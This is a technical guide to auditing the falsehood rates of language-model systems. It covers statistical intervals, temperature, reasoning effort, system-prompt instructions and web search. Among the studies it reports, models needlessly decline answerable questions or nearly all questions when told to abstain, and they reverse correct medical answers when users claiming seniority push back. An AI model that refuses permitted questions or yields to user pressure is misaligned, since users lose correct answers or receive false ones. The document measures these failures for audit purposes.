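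An auditor can get an interval with guaranteed coverage by picking one answer at random from each prompt. Those 200 answers are independent, whatever ρ is. If eight of them are false, the exact interval is 1.7% to 7.7%. This interval is wider because the calculation ignores the other 1,800 answers.

| Method | 95% interval for the example |
|---|---|
| Pooled answers | 3.1% to 4.9% |
| Clustered standard error | 1.8% to 6.2% |
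| Cluster bootstrap | 2.0% to 6.3% |
| Bayesian beta-binomial | about 2% to 6.5% |
| Wilson with effective sample size | 2.3% to 6.8% |
| Exact binomial with effective sample size | 2.1% to 6.9% |
| Exact binomial, one answer per prompt | 1.7% to 7.7% |

Every method that allows for the grouping puts the upper end well above 5%, so the dispute wouldn't change this decision, but it could for a system with a measured rate of 2.5%. The auditor should therefore name the method before seeing the results.

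### No false answers at all

If all 2,000 answers are true, most of these methods fail. The clustered standard error is zero, and every bootstrap sample without an added failure has a rate of zero, so both methods give an interval of zero width. The effective sample size becomes zero divided by zero. A perfect score also gives no information about ρ, since there are no errors to occur together.

The exact approach still works when an audit finds no false answers. If the true rate of false answers is p, the chance of finding none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. The bound is 0.15% for 2,000 independent answers, but 1.5% if only the 200 prompts count as independent.

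The higher bound is the one to report when nothing is known about ρ. Asking each prompt once would have given 200 independent true answers, for which the exact bound is 1.5%. The other 1,800 answers may lower the bound, but how far depends on a correlation that the audit can't estimate. Kaur notes that any positive correlation makes a result with no false answers more likely. A system with a falsehood rate of 1% would practically never give 2,000 true answers if errors were independent, but it would do so 13% of the time if each prompt produced either only false answers or only true ones.

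An earlier audit of a similar system may provide a value for ρ. If ρ is 0.61, the effective sample size is 308 and the bound is 0.97%, while the beta-binomial model gives a bound of 0.63%. The effective-sample-size shortcut, which Kaur rejects, is more cautious here, but both bounds depend on a ρ taken from another audit. The Bayesian method has a similar problem, because its result then depends on the prior for d.

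Fifty-nine independently drawn prompts with no false answers are enough to put the upper bound on the false-answer rate below 5%. By Kaur's calculation, it takes 299 such prompts to rule out a rate of 1% and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

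## Temperature and reasoning effort

Lowering the temperature can raise a system's falsehood rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, also has effects that are hard to predict. Turning reasoning on often reduces errors, but more of it may not reduce them further, and on some questions it increases them.

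### How temperature changes the error rate

A lower temperature makes a prompt's most likely answer even more likely, whether that answer is true or false. Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers, one true and one false, and the false one has probability q at a temperature of 1. By the softmax formula, its probability at temperature T is

qᵃ / [qᵃ + (1 − q)ᵃ], where a = 1/T.

| Error rate at temperature 1 | At 0 | At 0.5 | At 2 |
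|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.2% | 25% |
| 40% | 0% | 30.8% | 44.9% |
| 60% | 100% | 69.2% | 55.1% |
| 90% | 100% | 98.8% | 75% |

In the audit of 200 prompts with a falsehood rate of 4%, the model always failed two prompts and failed another 12 about half the time. At temperature 0, the model's answer to each of those 12 would be either always true or always false, apart from small rounding effects. The falsehood rate would drop to 1% if all 12 answers were true, rise to 7% if all were false, and stay at 4% if they split evenly. Ten repeats at the original temperature can't show whether a prompt with an error rate near one half will get a true or false answer at temperature 0.

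With more than two candidate answers, greedy decoding (temperature 0) can choose the right one even if its probability is below 50%. If the right date has a probability of 40% and six wrong dates have 10% each, the model is wrong 60% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. Greedy decoding can also increase errors when there are several ways to write the truth. If three correct wordings have 20% each and one false answer has 40%, the error rate is 40% at temperature 1 and 100% at temperature 0. In longer answers, greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most likely complete answer.

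In Miller's true/false examples, setting the temperature to 0 can triple the variance between prompts. In one example, it also lowers the falsehood rate from 33% to 25% and raises the variance between prompts about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. With 200 prompts and unlimited repeats, the standard error in that example would be 1.4 percentage points at temperature 1 and 3.1 at temperature 0. An audit at temperature 0 would therefore be less precise and would measure a falsehood rate that users never experience.

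An audit should therefore use the temperature of the deployed system. The convenience of repeatable answers does not justify testing at temperature 0 if the operator runs the system at a different temperature.

### Conflicting results on temperature

Roig ran each of the 35 models in the document study eight times at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Some models were tested at several document lengths or on several types of chip, which gave 90 combinations to compare. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 combinations (60%), but one of the higher temperatures produced the least fabrication on the trap questions in 48 (53%). Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

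The fabrication count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools three higher temperatures against a single lower one. If temperature made no difference, each setting would be best in about a quarter of the comparisons, so one of the three higher ones would be best in about 75%, but this happened in only 53%. A result near one half would also occur if fabrication rose steadily with temperature in half the combinations and fell steadily in the other half.

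Fabrication rates for two versions of DeepSeek's model moved in opposite directions as temperature rose. DeepSeek V3 fabricated answers to nearly 29% of trap questions at temperature 0 on both types of chip, and to 26.5% at the higher temperature where it did best. V3.1's rate rose by about 2 points with temperature on Nvidia chips. Neither change is larger than the difference in rates between two identical servers, so either could be noise.

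Most of the effects on accuracy were also small. With the shortest documents, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 points. But the gap was 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 for Llama 3.1 405B, a model more than 100 times as large, so an auditor can't assume that large models are insensitive to temperature.

Fan and colleagues found that temperature had almost no effect on hallucination rates in conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. GLM-4.7 averaged 77.1%, 77.2% and 77.5% at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1. Results for single subjects varied more. On legal questions, GLM-4.7's rate was 64.6% at 0.6 and 69.4% at 1. If claims from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1, chance could produce a gap of about 5 points between two such rates. The test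 therefore rules out a large effect but not an effect of a few points, which could decide whether a system passes a 5% limit.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of little-known facts, put the same 1,094 questions to four open-weight models at temperatures of 0 and 1, with every other setting fixed. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. McNemar's test, which checks whether more verdicts changed in one direction than in the other, showed no significant imbalance. Verdicts on individual questions may still have changed in both directions, as they would if low temperature fixed some errors and made others permanent.

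Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, instead found large and steady losses in accuracy as temperature rose. They tested five models on three sets of short factual questions, with ten answers at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Accuracy fell for every model on all three sets. The two Llama models, with three and eight billion parameters, did worst and lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters held up better.

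The selection of questions explains much of this result. For each model and data set, Fastowski and colleagues kept 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. They kept the prompts in the top two rows of the table above, where a higher temperature adds errors, and left out those in the bottom two, where it removes some. This suits their aim of measuring how firmly a model holds a fact it knows, but it can't show how temperature affects a falsehood rate over all prompts.

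The range of temperatures a study tests also matters. La Rosa (2026) reports in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that deployed systems mostly use defaults between 0.6 and 1. La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models at 0.7, 1 and 1.3. Between 0.7 and 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, while the other seven lost at most 10. A study that stops at 1 could miss such large losses, while one that goes up to 2 may mostly measure behaviour that users never see.

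The type of question probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Fastowski and colleagues found that models retained numbers better than people's names, perhaps because a name usually takes more tokens and each token is another chance for error. Fan and colleagues chose questions so hard that most claims were false at any temperature. If nearly all of a model's candidate answers are false, it makes little difference which one it picks. They also cite a 2025 study of attempts to provoke hallucinations in clinical decision support, in which Omar and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 0 did not significantly reduce hallucinations. A misleading prompt may make a false answer the most likely one, and lowering the temperature can't correct that.

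Token probabilities at temperature 0 predict the effect of temperature too weakly to replace a test at the deployed temperature. Fastowski and colleagues compared a model's initial uncertainty about an answer with the temperature at which it began to get that answer wrong more than half the time. The correlation was −0.48 on average for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini.

### Answers that never finish

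Extreme temperatures can also stop a model from answering. La Rosa's models lost accuracy at temperature 1.3 because some of their replies ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. La Rosa also tested truncation samplers such as top-p and min-p, which discard the least likely tokens before each draw. They helped mainly where high temperatures had seriously reduced accuracy, and none improved models whose accuracy was already stable.

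Roig saw more unfinished replies at temperature 0, where a model that starts repeating itself has no random draw to break the pattern. When Llama 3.1 8B worked with about 128,000 tokens of documents, 14% of its replies at temperature 0 ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 2% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the figures were 2.6% and 0.05%. With short documents, most models did not have this problem at any temperature.

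An unfinished reply may contain no statement to grade, so the auditor needs a rule for it. If 45 of 1,000 replies are false and 140 never finish, the falsehood rate is 4.5% of all replies but 5.2% of finished ones, so the system would meet a 5% limit only if unfinished replies were counted. The auditor should choose the denominator in advance and report the unfinished share separately, along with the maximum reply length. Otherwise a system could appear more truthful because it leaves more replies unfinished.

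### Models with a fixed temperature

Some providers don't let users set the temperature. Fan and colleagues could not change it for the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models, so they used the default. Google allows changes for Gemini 3 but strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Fan and colleagues followed this advice and ran most other models at 0. Their ranking therefore compares models run at different temperatures, though their own temperature tests suggest that this made little difference.

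When a model's temperature is fixed, the auditor has to test it at the same setting that users get. Greedy decoding is not available, so the auditor must repeat prompts to learn how consistent the answers are. The provider might also change the default later, which is a reason to record the test date as well as the model version.

### Reasoning effort

Many recent models can reason in writing before they answer, and some let the user choose how much. Fan and colleagues tested two models at several levels of effort on the legal questions, without web search:

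| Model | Effort | Hallucinated claims | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,073 |

Going from no reasoning to low effort cut GPT-5.2's rate by more than a third, far too large a change to be chance. The differences between low, medium and high effort are less certain. The rise from low to medium is within the roughly 5-point margin for the temperature results. For Opus 4.5, more effort made no clear difference.

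Fan and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning leads to longer and more detailed answers, which give a model more chances to be wrong. Their error rate can't fully reflect this because they checked at most five claims from each reply. An audit would be more sensitive to length if it counted an answer as false whenever any claim in it was false. If 10% of claims were false and errors were independent, 41% of five-claim answers and 65% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one false claim.

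The benefit of reasoning also depends on the model and subject. Averaged over all four subjects, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, but on medical questions the rate rose from 72.7% to 74.0%. DeepSeek averaged 76.8% in reasoning mode and 75.8% in its ordinary mode. In a separate test of short questions about obscure or invented things, GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more often when it reasoned, while DeepSeek showed the opposite trend. Reasoning can thus change a model's falsehood rate by changing how often it answers, even if it has no more information than before.

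*HalluWorld* (2026) found that extended thinking lowered models' error rates on one type of question and raised them on another. On perceptual questions, which a model can answer by reading the supplied context carefully, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus 4.6. On causal questions, which require the model to work out what would happen next, it rose from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus 4.6. The paper suggests, but did not directly test, that longer reasoning gives a model more room to invent plausible intermediate steps. If a set of questions contained only these two types, thinking would lower Sonnet 4.6's overall error rate when fewer than about 28% were causal and raise it when more were. An auditor whose prompts have a different mix from users' questions could therefore get the direction of the effect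 wrong.

Reasoning can also lead a model to answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared the thinking and non-thinking modes of Qwen3 models on trivia questions and found some that the model answered correctly only without thinking. Its examples suggest that when a model is unsure of a fact, longer thinking adds no evidence and may lead it to confuse one person or place with another.

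*Thinking to Recall* (2026) examined the related facts that models recall while reasoning, which can help them reach the right answer but may themselves be false. The study took 100 answers with reasoning for each question and used a second model with web search to check the facts in that reasoning. Final answers were false more often when the reasoning contained false facts. Because hard questions could cause both, the study also compared reasoning with and without false facts on the same question. An error early in the reasoning can thus carry into the answer, much as an early error in a conversation can carry into later turns.

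Comparing different models gives weaker evidence about reasoning effort than varying the effort of one model, because the models also differ in their training. This limits one finding of *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, that reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones. *PhantomBench* also changed only the effort level of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. That result needs some caution too, because the model often ran past the length limit at medium and high effort, and a reply that never reaches an answer may not count as a hallucination.

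Some researchers have suggested that training or prompting a model to reason better makes it less reliable on facts. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this trade-off in 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions in which a specific change both improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability. The trade-off may still exist, but an auditor shouldn't assume it, or its opposite, for a system that nobody has tested at both reasoning settings.

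The default effort differs between providers. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the default was medium for GPT-5.2's thinking mode and high for Claude, while Gemini 3 adjusted its effort to the question. An auditor should record the actual level where the provider reveals it. If users can choose the level, the auditor needs results at each one and an estimate of how often people use it. Based on GPT-5.2's legal results, a service that answered 70% of questions without reasoning and 30% at high effort would have a hallucination rate of about 40%, which differs from the rate at either setting.

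## System prompts and answering instructions

An operator can change a system's falsehood rate by editing the system prompt, without changing the model. Some instructions affect whether the model answers. A model that says "I don't know" more often makes fewer false statements, but also fewer correct ones. Other instructions, such as a request for brevity or a warning that the user may be mistaken, affect what the model says when it does answer.

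### Requests for short answers

Operators often ask for short answers because they are cheaper and faster. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested how this request affects 17 models. The researchers work at Giskard, which sells testing services for AI systems. The questions came from satirical articles in English, French and Spanish. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. A model failed if it presented the satire as fact. About half the prompts had a neutral instruction, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and the rest had a similar one that also asked for brevity.

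Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when asked to be brief, with drops of up to 20%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among them, while GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B showed no significant effect. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's post about the results, suggests that a model needs space to explain why a question's premise is false. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

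Giskard benefits commercially when models look unreliable, though it has published its code, prompts and a set of questions so others can check the result. The choice of questions is a bigger limitation, because questions with false premises need a rebuttal and ordinary questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, don't. Brevity could even lower the falsehood rate on ordinary questions if the auditor marks an answer false whenever it contains a false claim, because short answers contain fewer claims. The effect of a brevity instruction on a whole audit therefore depends on how many users ask questions with false premises.

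The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and none were reasoning models. Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* found that newer models were not consistently better on hallucination, but this doesn't show whether brevity still makes them hallucinate more.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

Suppose a system gives 90 correct answers and 8 false ones per 100 prompts, and declines to answer the other two. The operator then adds an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure:

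| Per 100 prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 80 |
| False answers | 8 | 3 |
| Declined | 2 | 17 |
| False answers per prompt | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| False answers per attempted answer | 8.2% | 3.6% |

The falsehood rate is the number of false answers divided by the number of prompts, including those answered "I don't know", and it falls from 8% to 3%. A user deciding how far to trust an answer needs the rate per attempted answer, which is 3/83, or 3.6%, after the change. With a limit of 5%, the system fails before the change and passes after it on either measure.

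Users lost ten correct answers to avoid five false ones, which neither rate shows. If a false answer does twice as much harm as a correct answer does good, the two versions are equally useful, since 90 − 2 × 8 and 80 − 2 × 3 both equal 74. The new version is better only if false answers are more harmful than that. Users can't make this judgement unless the certificate also gives the abstention rate, the share of prompts the system declined. Without it, a system could earn a perfect score by refusing every question.

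One small model came close to doing this. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked three models questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions that includes many obscure ones. They compared a plain request for an answer with an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Their results work out as follows per 100 questions:

| Model | Instruction | Correct | False | Declined | False per attempted answer |
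|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain | 45.3 | 51.7 | 3.0 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" | 22.6 | 6.4 | 71.0 | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain | 55.5 | 44.4 | 0.1 | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" | 47.5 | 22.9 | 29.6 | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 30.5 | 65.8 | 3.7 | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 12.1% |

With the instruction, Llama 3 8B would meet almost any limit on false answers per prompt, but it answered only about two questions in a thousand. Gemini lost the fewest correct answers for each false one it avoided.

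Zong and colleagues then made the models give a best guess on every question they had declined, to see which answers they had been withholding. The instruction had made GPT-5 mini more selective, but the model had withheld 53% of its correct answers along with 88% of its false ones.

An instruction can also change the two rates by very different amounts. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. When it had to choose an answer, it was wrong on 36.3% of them. The researchers then added an option to abstain and urged the model to be careful, warning it that some questions might have no correct option (in fact, all of them had one). GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on 56.6%. The error rate per question fell by almost two thirds,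 but the rate per attempted answer fell only from 36.3% to 30.9%. Under the same instruction, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on just 4% of questions, so an operator can't assume that an instruction will work the same way on a different model.

Abstention also complicates comparisons between models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's 58.7%, because Llama declined 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%. Instructions to abstain can also make a model decline questions it could answer. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o gave no unsupported answers when told to abstain if it lacked evidence, but it needlessly declined 10% of the answerable questions.

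An abstention instruction affects an audit's precision as well as the rate it measures. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence was by far the best predictor of whether it abstained. The remaining false answers are therefore likely to be ones the model is confident about, and these tend to recur when the auditor repeats the prompt. The instruction may well raise the correlation ρ, so the auditor should estimate it again. The rate per attempted answer must also allow for uneven clusters, because ten repeats might produce ten attempts on one prompt and two on another. The clustered standard error accounts for this if m_c counts only attempted answers.

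### Stated confidence targets

An instruction to abstain "when uncertain" leaves the model to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the threshold. They argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing, since "I don't know" scores zero and a guess has some chance of scoring a point. Under their proposal, the prompt or system message would ask the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

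c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.) In the example with 100 prompts, the two versions of the system were equally useful when a false answer cost 2 points, so the more cautious version is better for targets above two thirds.

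Kalai and colleagues propose this as a way to make evaluations fairer but don't report an experiment on it. Experiments by others suggest that models respond to such instructions without following the arithmetic. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that it would get 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under this scoring, answering is better than saying "I don't know" only above 70% confidence, so a model that judges its confidence well should get at most 30% of its attempted answers wrong. GPT-5 mini got 41.8% wrong. Adding five general principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence, lowered this to 35.5%.

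They then tested extreme payoffs. A penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer should have raised the threshold to 99.4%, yet 42.5% of the attempted answers were false, practically the same as before. A reward of 40 points for "I don't know" reduced that share to 28.5%. With that reward, a model that maximised its score would never have answered, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of the answers it could get right. An operator who writes a 90% target into the system prompt therefore can't assume that 90% of the answers will be correct.

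An auditor shouldn't add a confidence target that the operator doesn't use. The target would probably lower the measured falsehood rate, but users would be talking to a system without it.

### Warnings about false information

A one-line warning in the prompt can make models much less likely to elaborate on false information from users. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 medical cases, each with one invented test, sign or condition, and gave them to six models. A response counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. The average hallucination rate was 66% with default settings and 44% with a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations. That prompt added a one-line reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With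 Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%.

A follow-up study, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-5 accepted the invented detail in 65% of runs without a mitigation prompt and 7.67% with one. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a mitigation prompt and better with one, although the figures come from separate experiments. A ranking of models under one system prompt may not hold under another.

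Every case in the first study contained an invented detail, so the warning was always justified. In a hospital, most details would be genuine, and the same warning might lead a model to doubt a real but rare condition. An auditor who tests a warning like this should also include cases with no invented details.

### Personas, citations and facts about the user

System prompts often give the model a role, such as "You are an experienced tax adviser". This could make the model less likely to answer "I don't know", or make its answers longer, and either could raise the falsehood rate. The role could also lead the model to draw on more relevant knowledge. To measure the effect, the auditor has to add or remove the role and change nothing else. The *Phare* comparison can't measure this effect because Le Jeune and colleagues used an "expert at answering questions" role in both the neutral and the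 short-answer prompts.

An instruction to cite sources could raise a model's measured error rate even if its statements were just as accurate as before, because a correct statement with an invented reference is an error under the grading rule that Fan and colleagues used. The instruction could also make the model drop claims it can't support. Reporting false statements and bad citations separately would show which of these happened.

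Many systems also give the model facts about the user, from a profile or from memory of earlier conversations, which may make the model agree with the user too readily. Le Jeune and colleagues presented false or controversial claims either tentatively or confidently, for instance by attributing them to an extremely smart teacher. The confident versions significantly lowered accuracy for 10 of the 17 models, by up to 15%. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review, describes EchoBench, a similar test with medical images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a correct answer in 46% of the adversarial trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Users who presented themselves as senior physicians were the most effective at pressuring the models. A profile that identifies the user as a physician might have some of the same effect, though a job title alone is weaker pressure than a doctor insisting on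 a wrong answer.

Personal details can also change a model's advice when the user isn't insisting on anything. Omar and colleagues gave GPT-5 500 emergency cases, each with 32 different sociodemographic labels and once without a label, keeping the clinical facts the same. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental-health assessment in every case. A recommendation isn't simply true or false, but an audit that used only prompts without personal details would miss any similar effect on factual answers.

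Adding facts about the task to a prompt is more obviously helpful, but the evidence for it can be weaker than it looks. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving GPT-5 structured data about industrial equipment produced a better response than an unmodified prompt in all 100 trials. The trials repeated a single task, so they form one cluster. GPT-5 also judged its own responses without reference answers, so the result shows which responses it preferred on that task, not how often they were true.

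### Rewording or a changed instruction

All of these edits change the model's task or the information it receives. An operator may also reword an instruction without intending to change its meaning. Messing treats two prompts as versions of the same prompt only if they share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. "Keep your answer short" is a rewording of "Answer briefly", but "Answer in one word" is a new instruction because it changes the format.

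Researchers disagree about how much rewording matters. In Messing's experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance. That result is less relevant because the analysis used a fixed set of model responses and reworded the graders' instructions rather than the tested models'.

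Romanou and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *Brittlebench* (2026). They altered existing benchmarks in ways that preserved meaning, and both scores and model rankings changed substantially. Messing reports that these alterations explained nearly half of the variance in performance. Messing also cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting choices alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy.

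Part of the disagreement comes from using shares of variance, which depend on the size of the test. Suppose accuracy is 85% and different wordings shift it with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. In a test with 200 independent questions and one wording, the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 2.5 points, so wording accounts for only about 5% of the variance. With 10,000 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions falls to 0.36 points and wording accounts for 74% of the variance. Wording has the same effect in both tests, but its share grows because extra questions reduce only the error from the choice of questions. An auditor should therefore look at the change in percentage points rather than the share of variance. The range of 1.4 points on MMLU is small for most purposes, but it could determine whether a system with a falsehood rate of 4% meets a 5% limit.

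The type of change also matters. *Brittlebench* alters the benchmark's inputs, which can include the questions, whereas an operator who edits a system prompt does not change users' questions. Choosing which paraphrases of a question to include is also part of sampling prompts, and each paraphrase belongs in the same cluster as the original question.

Even so, the wording of a standing instruction can determine whether it works. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the original wording, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. With 13 of 20 paraphrases written by another model, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. An average over many harmless rewordings would hide a case like this. It is safest to certify the exact text,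 and to test a few rewordings if the operator expects to edit it.

### A prompt change in a deployed assistant

In May 2025, Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed the Grok bot's prompt without authorisation on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

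xAI didn't report how many false answers the change caused, so the case can't show the size of the effect on a falsehood rate. But by the company's own account, an edit to the prompt was enough to change what a widely used assistant told people about a factual and political subject. An audit of Grok from the day before would have described a different configuration, even though the name of the product was the same.

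## Search, retrieval and other tools

Web search usually lowers a system's falsehood rate, but it can raise the rate when reliable pages are scarce or when the model would otherwise have declined to answer. With search, an audit's result also depends on when the auditor ran it, because web pages and search rankings change even when the model stays the same.

### From question to cited answer

In a typical system, the model first chooses whether to search and writes one or more queries. A search engine ranks the pages in its index, which is its stored record of the web or of the operator's own documents. Software then picks passages from the top pages and adds them to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model writes an answer and cites its sources. A false answer can start at any of these steps:

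| Step | What can go wrong | Settings that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing to search | The model relies on outdated training data | Whether search is off, optional or compulsory |
| Writing the query | The query contains the user's false premise | Model version, number of searches allowed |
| Ranking | An unreliable or old page comes first | Search provider, index date, location, domain filters (lists of allowed or blocked sites) |
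| Selecting passages | The software drops the passage with the answer | Number and length of passages |
| Reading | The model misreads a figure or ignores it | Model version, context length |
| Citing | The model cites a page that doesn't support its claim | Citation instructions |

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, traced most errors to search. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they generated 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News articles in six languages and put them to six models with web search. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% occurred when the search found nothing sufficiently relevant and 32.7% when it found a related source with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source.

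These shares are approximate because three AI models sorted the errors and all agreed on only 54.5% of them. Some of the answers marked wrong may also have been true. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a question about India's share of the world's merchant mariners. The BBC Hindi article put it at 7%, but the model found a figure of 10–12% on an English-language industry site and answered 10%. A truthfulness auditor would have to find out which figure was right before marking that answer false.

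The search provider affects which pages a model can use. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, probably in part because the BBC restricts automated copying of its site and some AI companies comply. All six models did worst in Hindi, where they often relied on English pages, averaging 79% accuracy against 89% to 91% in the other languages. Suzgun and colleagues sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely, so auditors should send queries from where users are.

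Adding more passages makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer, but it also lengthens the context. In Roig's document study, the lowest fabrication rate of any model was 1.19% with about 32,000 tokens of documents and nearly three times that with 128,000. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested fabricated answers to more than 10% of the trap questions. Only 11 of the 35 models took the longest test, so the results at different lengths don't cover the same set of models. Even so, the differences are large enough to matter when an auditor chooses how many passages to include.

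### Results with and without search

HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on coding. Fan and colleagues drew the research questions from the abstracts of papers and the medical ones from published guidelines, so that an automated grader could check the answers against documents. A second model wrote two follow-up questions for each conversation. The grader looked up the sources, reading full texts where necessary. For coding, it checked whole replies for invented software packages, functions and arguments.

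Fan and colleagues ran two of the models both with and without web search:

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
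| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate went up in two cases, Opus 4.5 on coding and GPT-5.2 on law, but chance could explain increases of 2 or 3 points in samples of this size. GPT-5.2 had the lower average without search but Opus 4.5 had the lower average with it, so an operator who compared them without search would have picked the worse one for a service that uses it.

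Models with search do far better on short factual questions. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search on SimpleQA, a set of questions with one short, undisputed answer each. About 3% of SimpleQA's items may contain errors, so little room for improvement remains. A model can often answer such a question from one sentence on one page. HalluHard requires long answers on specialised subjects, with a source for each factual claim.

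Error rates in long answers about well-documented subjects are low even without search. OpenAI reported hallucination rates for GPT-5-thinking on LongFact and FActScore, two tests that check the individual facts in long answers. With browsing, the rate fell from 1.1% to 0.7% on one part of LongFact, from 1.4% to 0.8% on the other, and from 3.7% to 1.0% on FActScore. Browsing thus removed about a third of the errors on the first part of LongFact and almost three quarters on FActScore.

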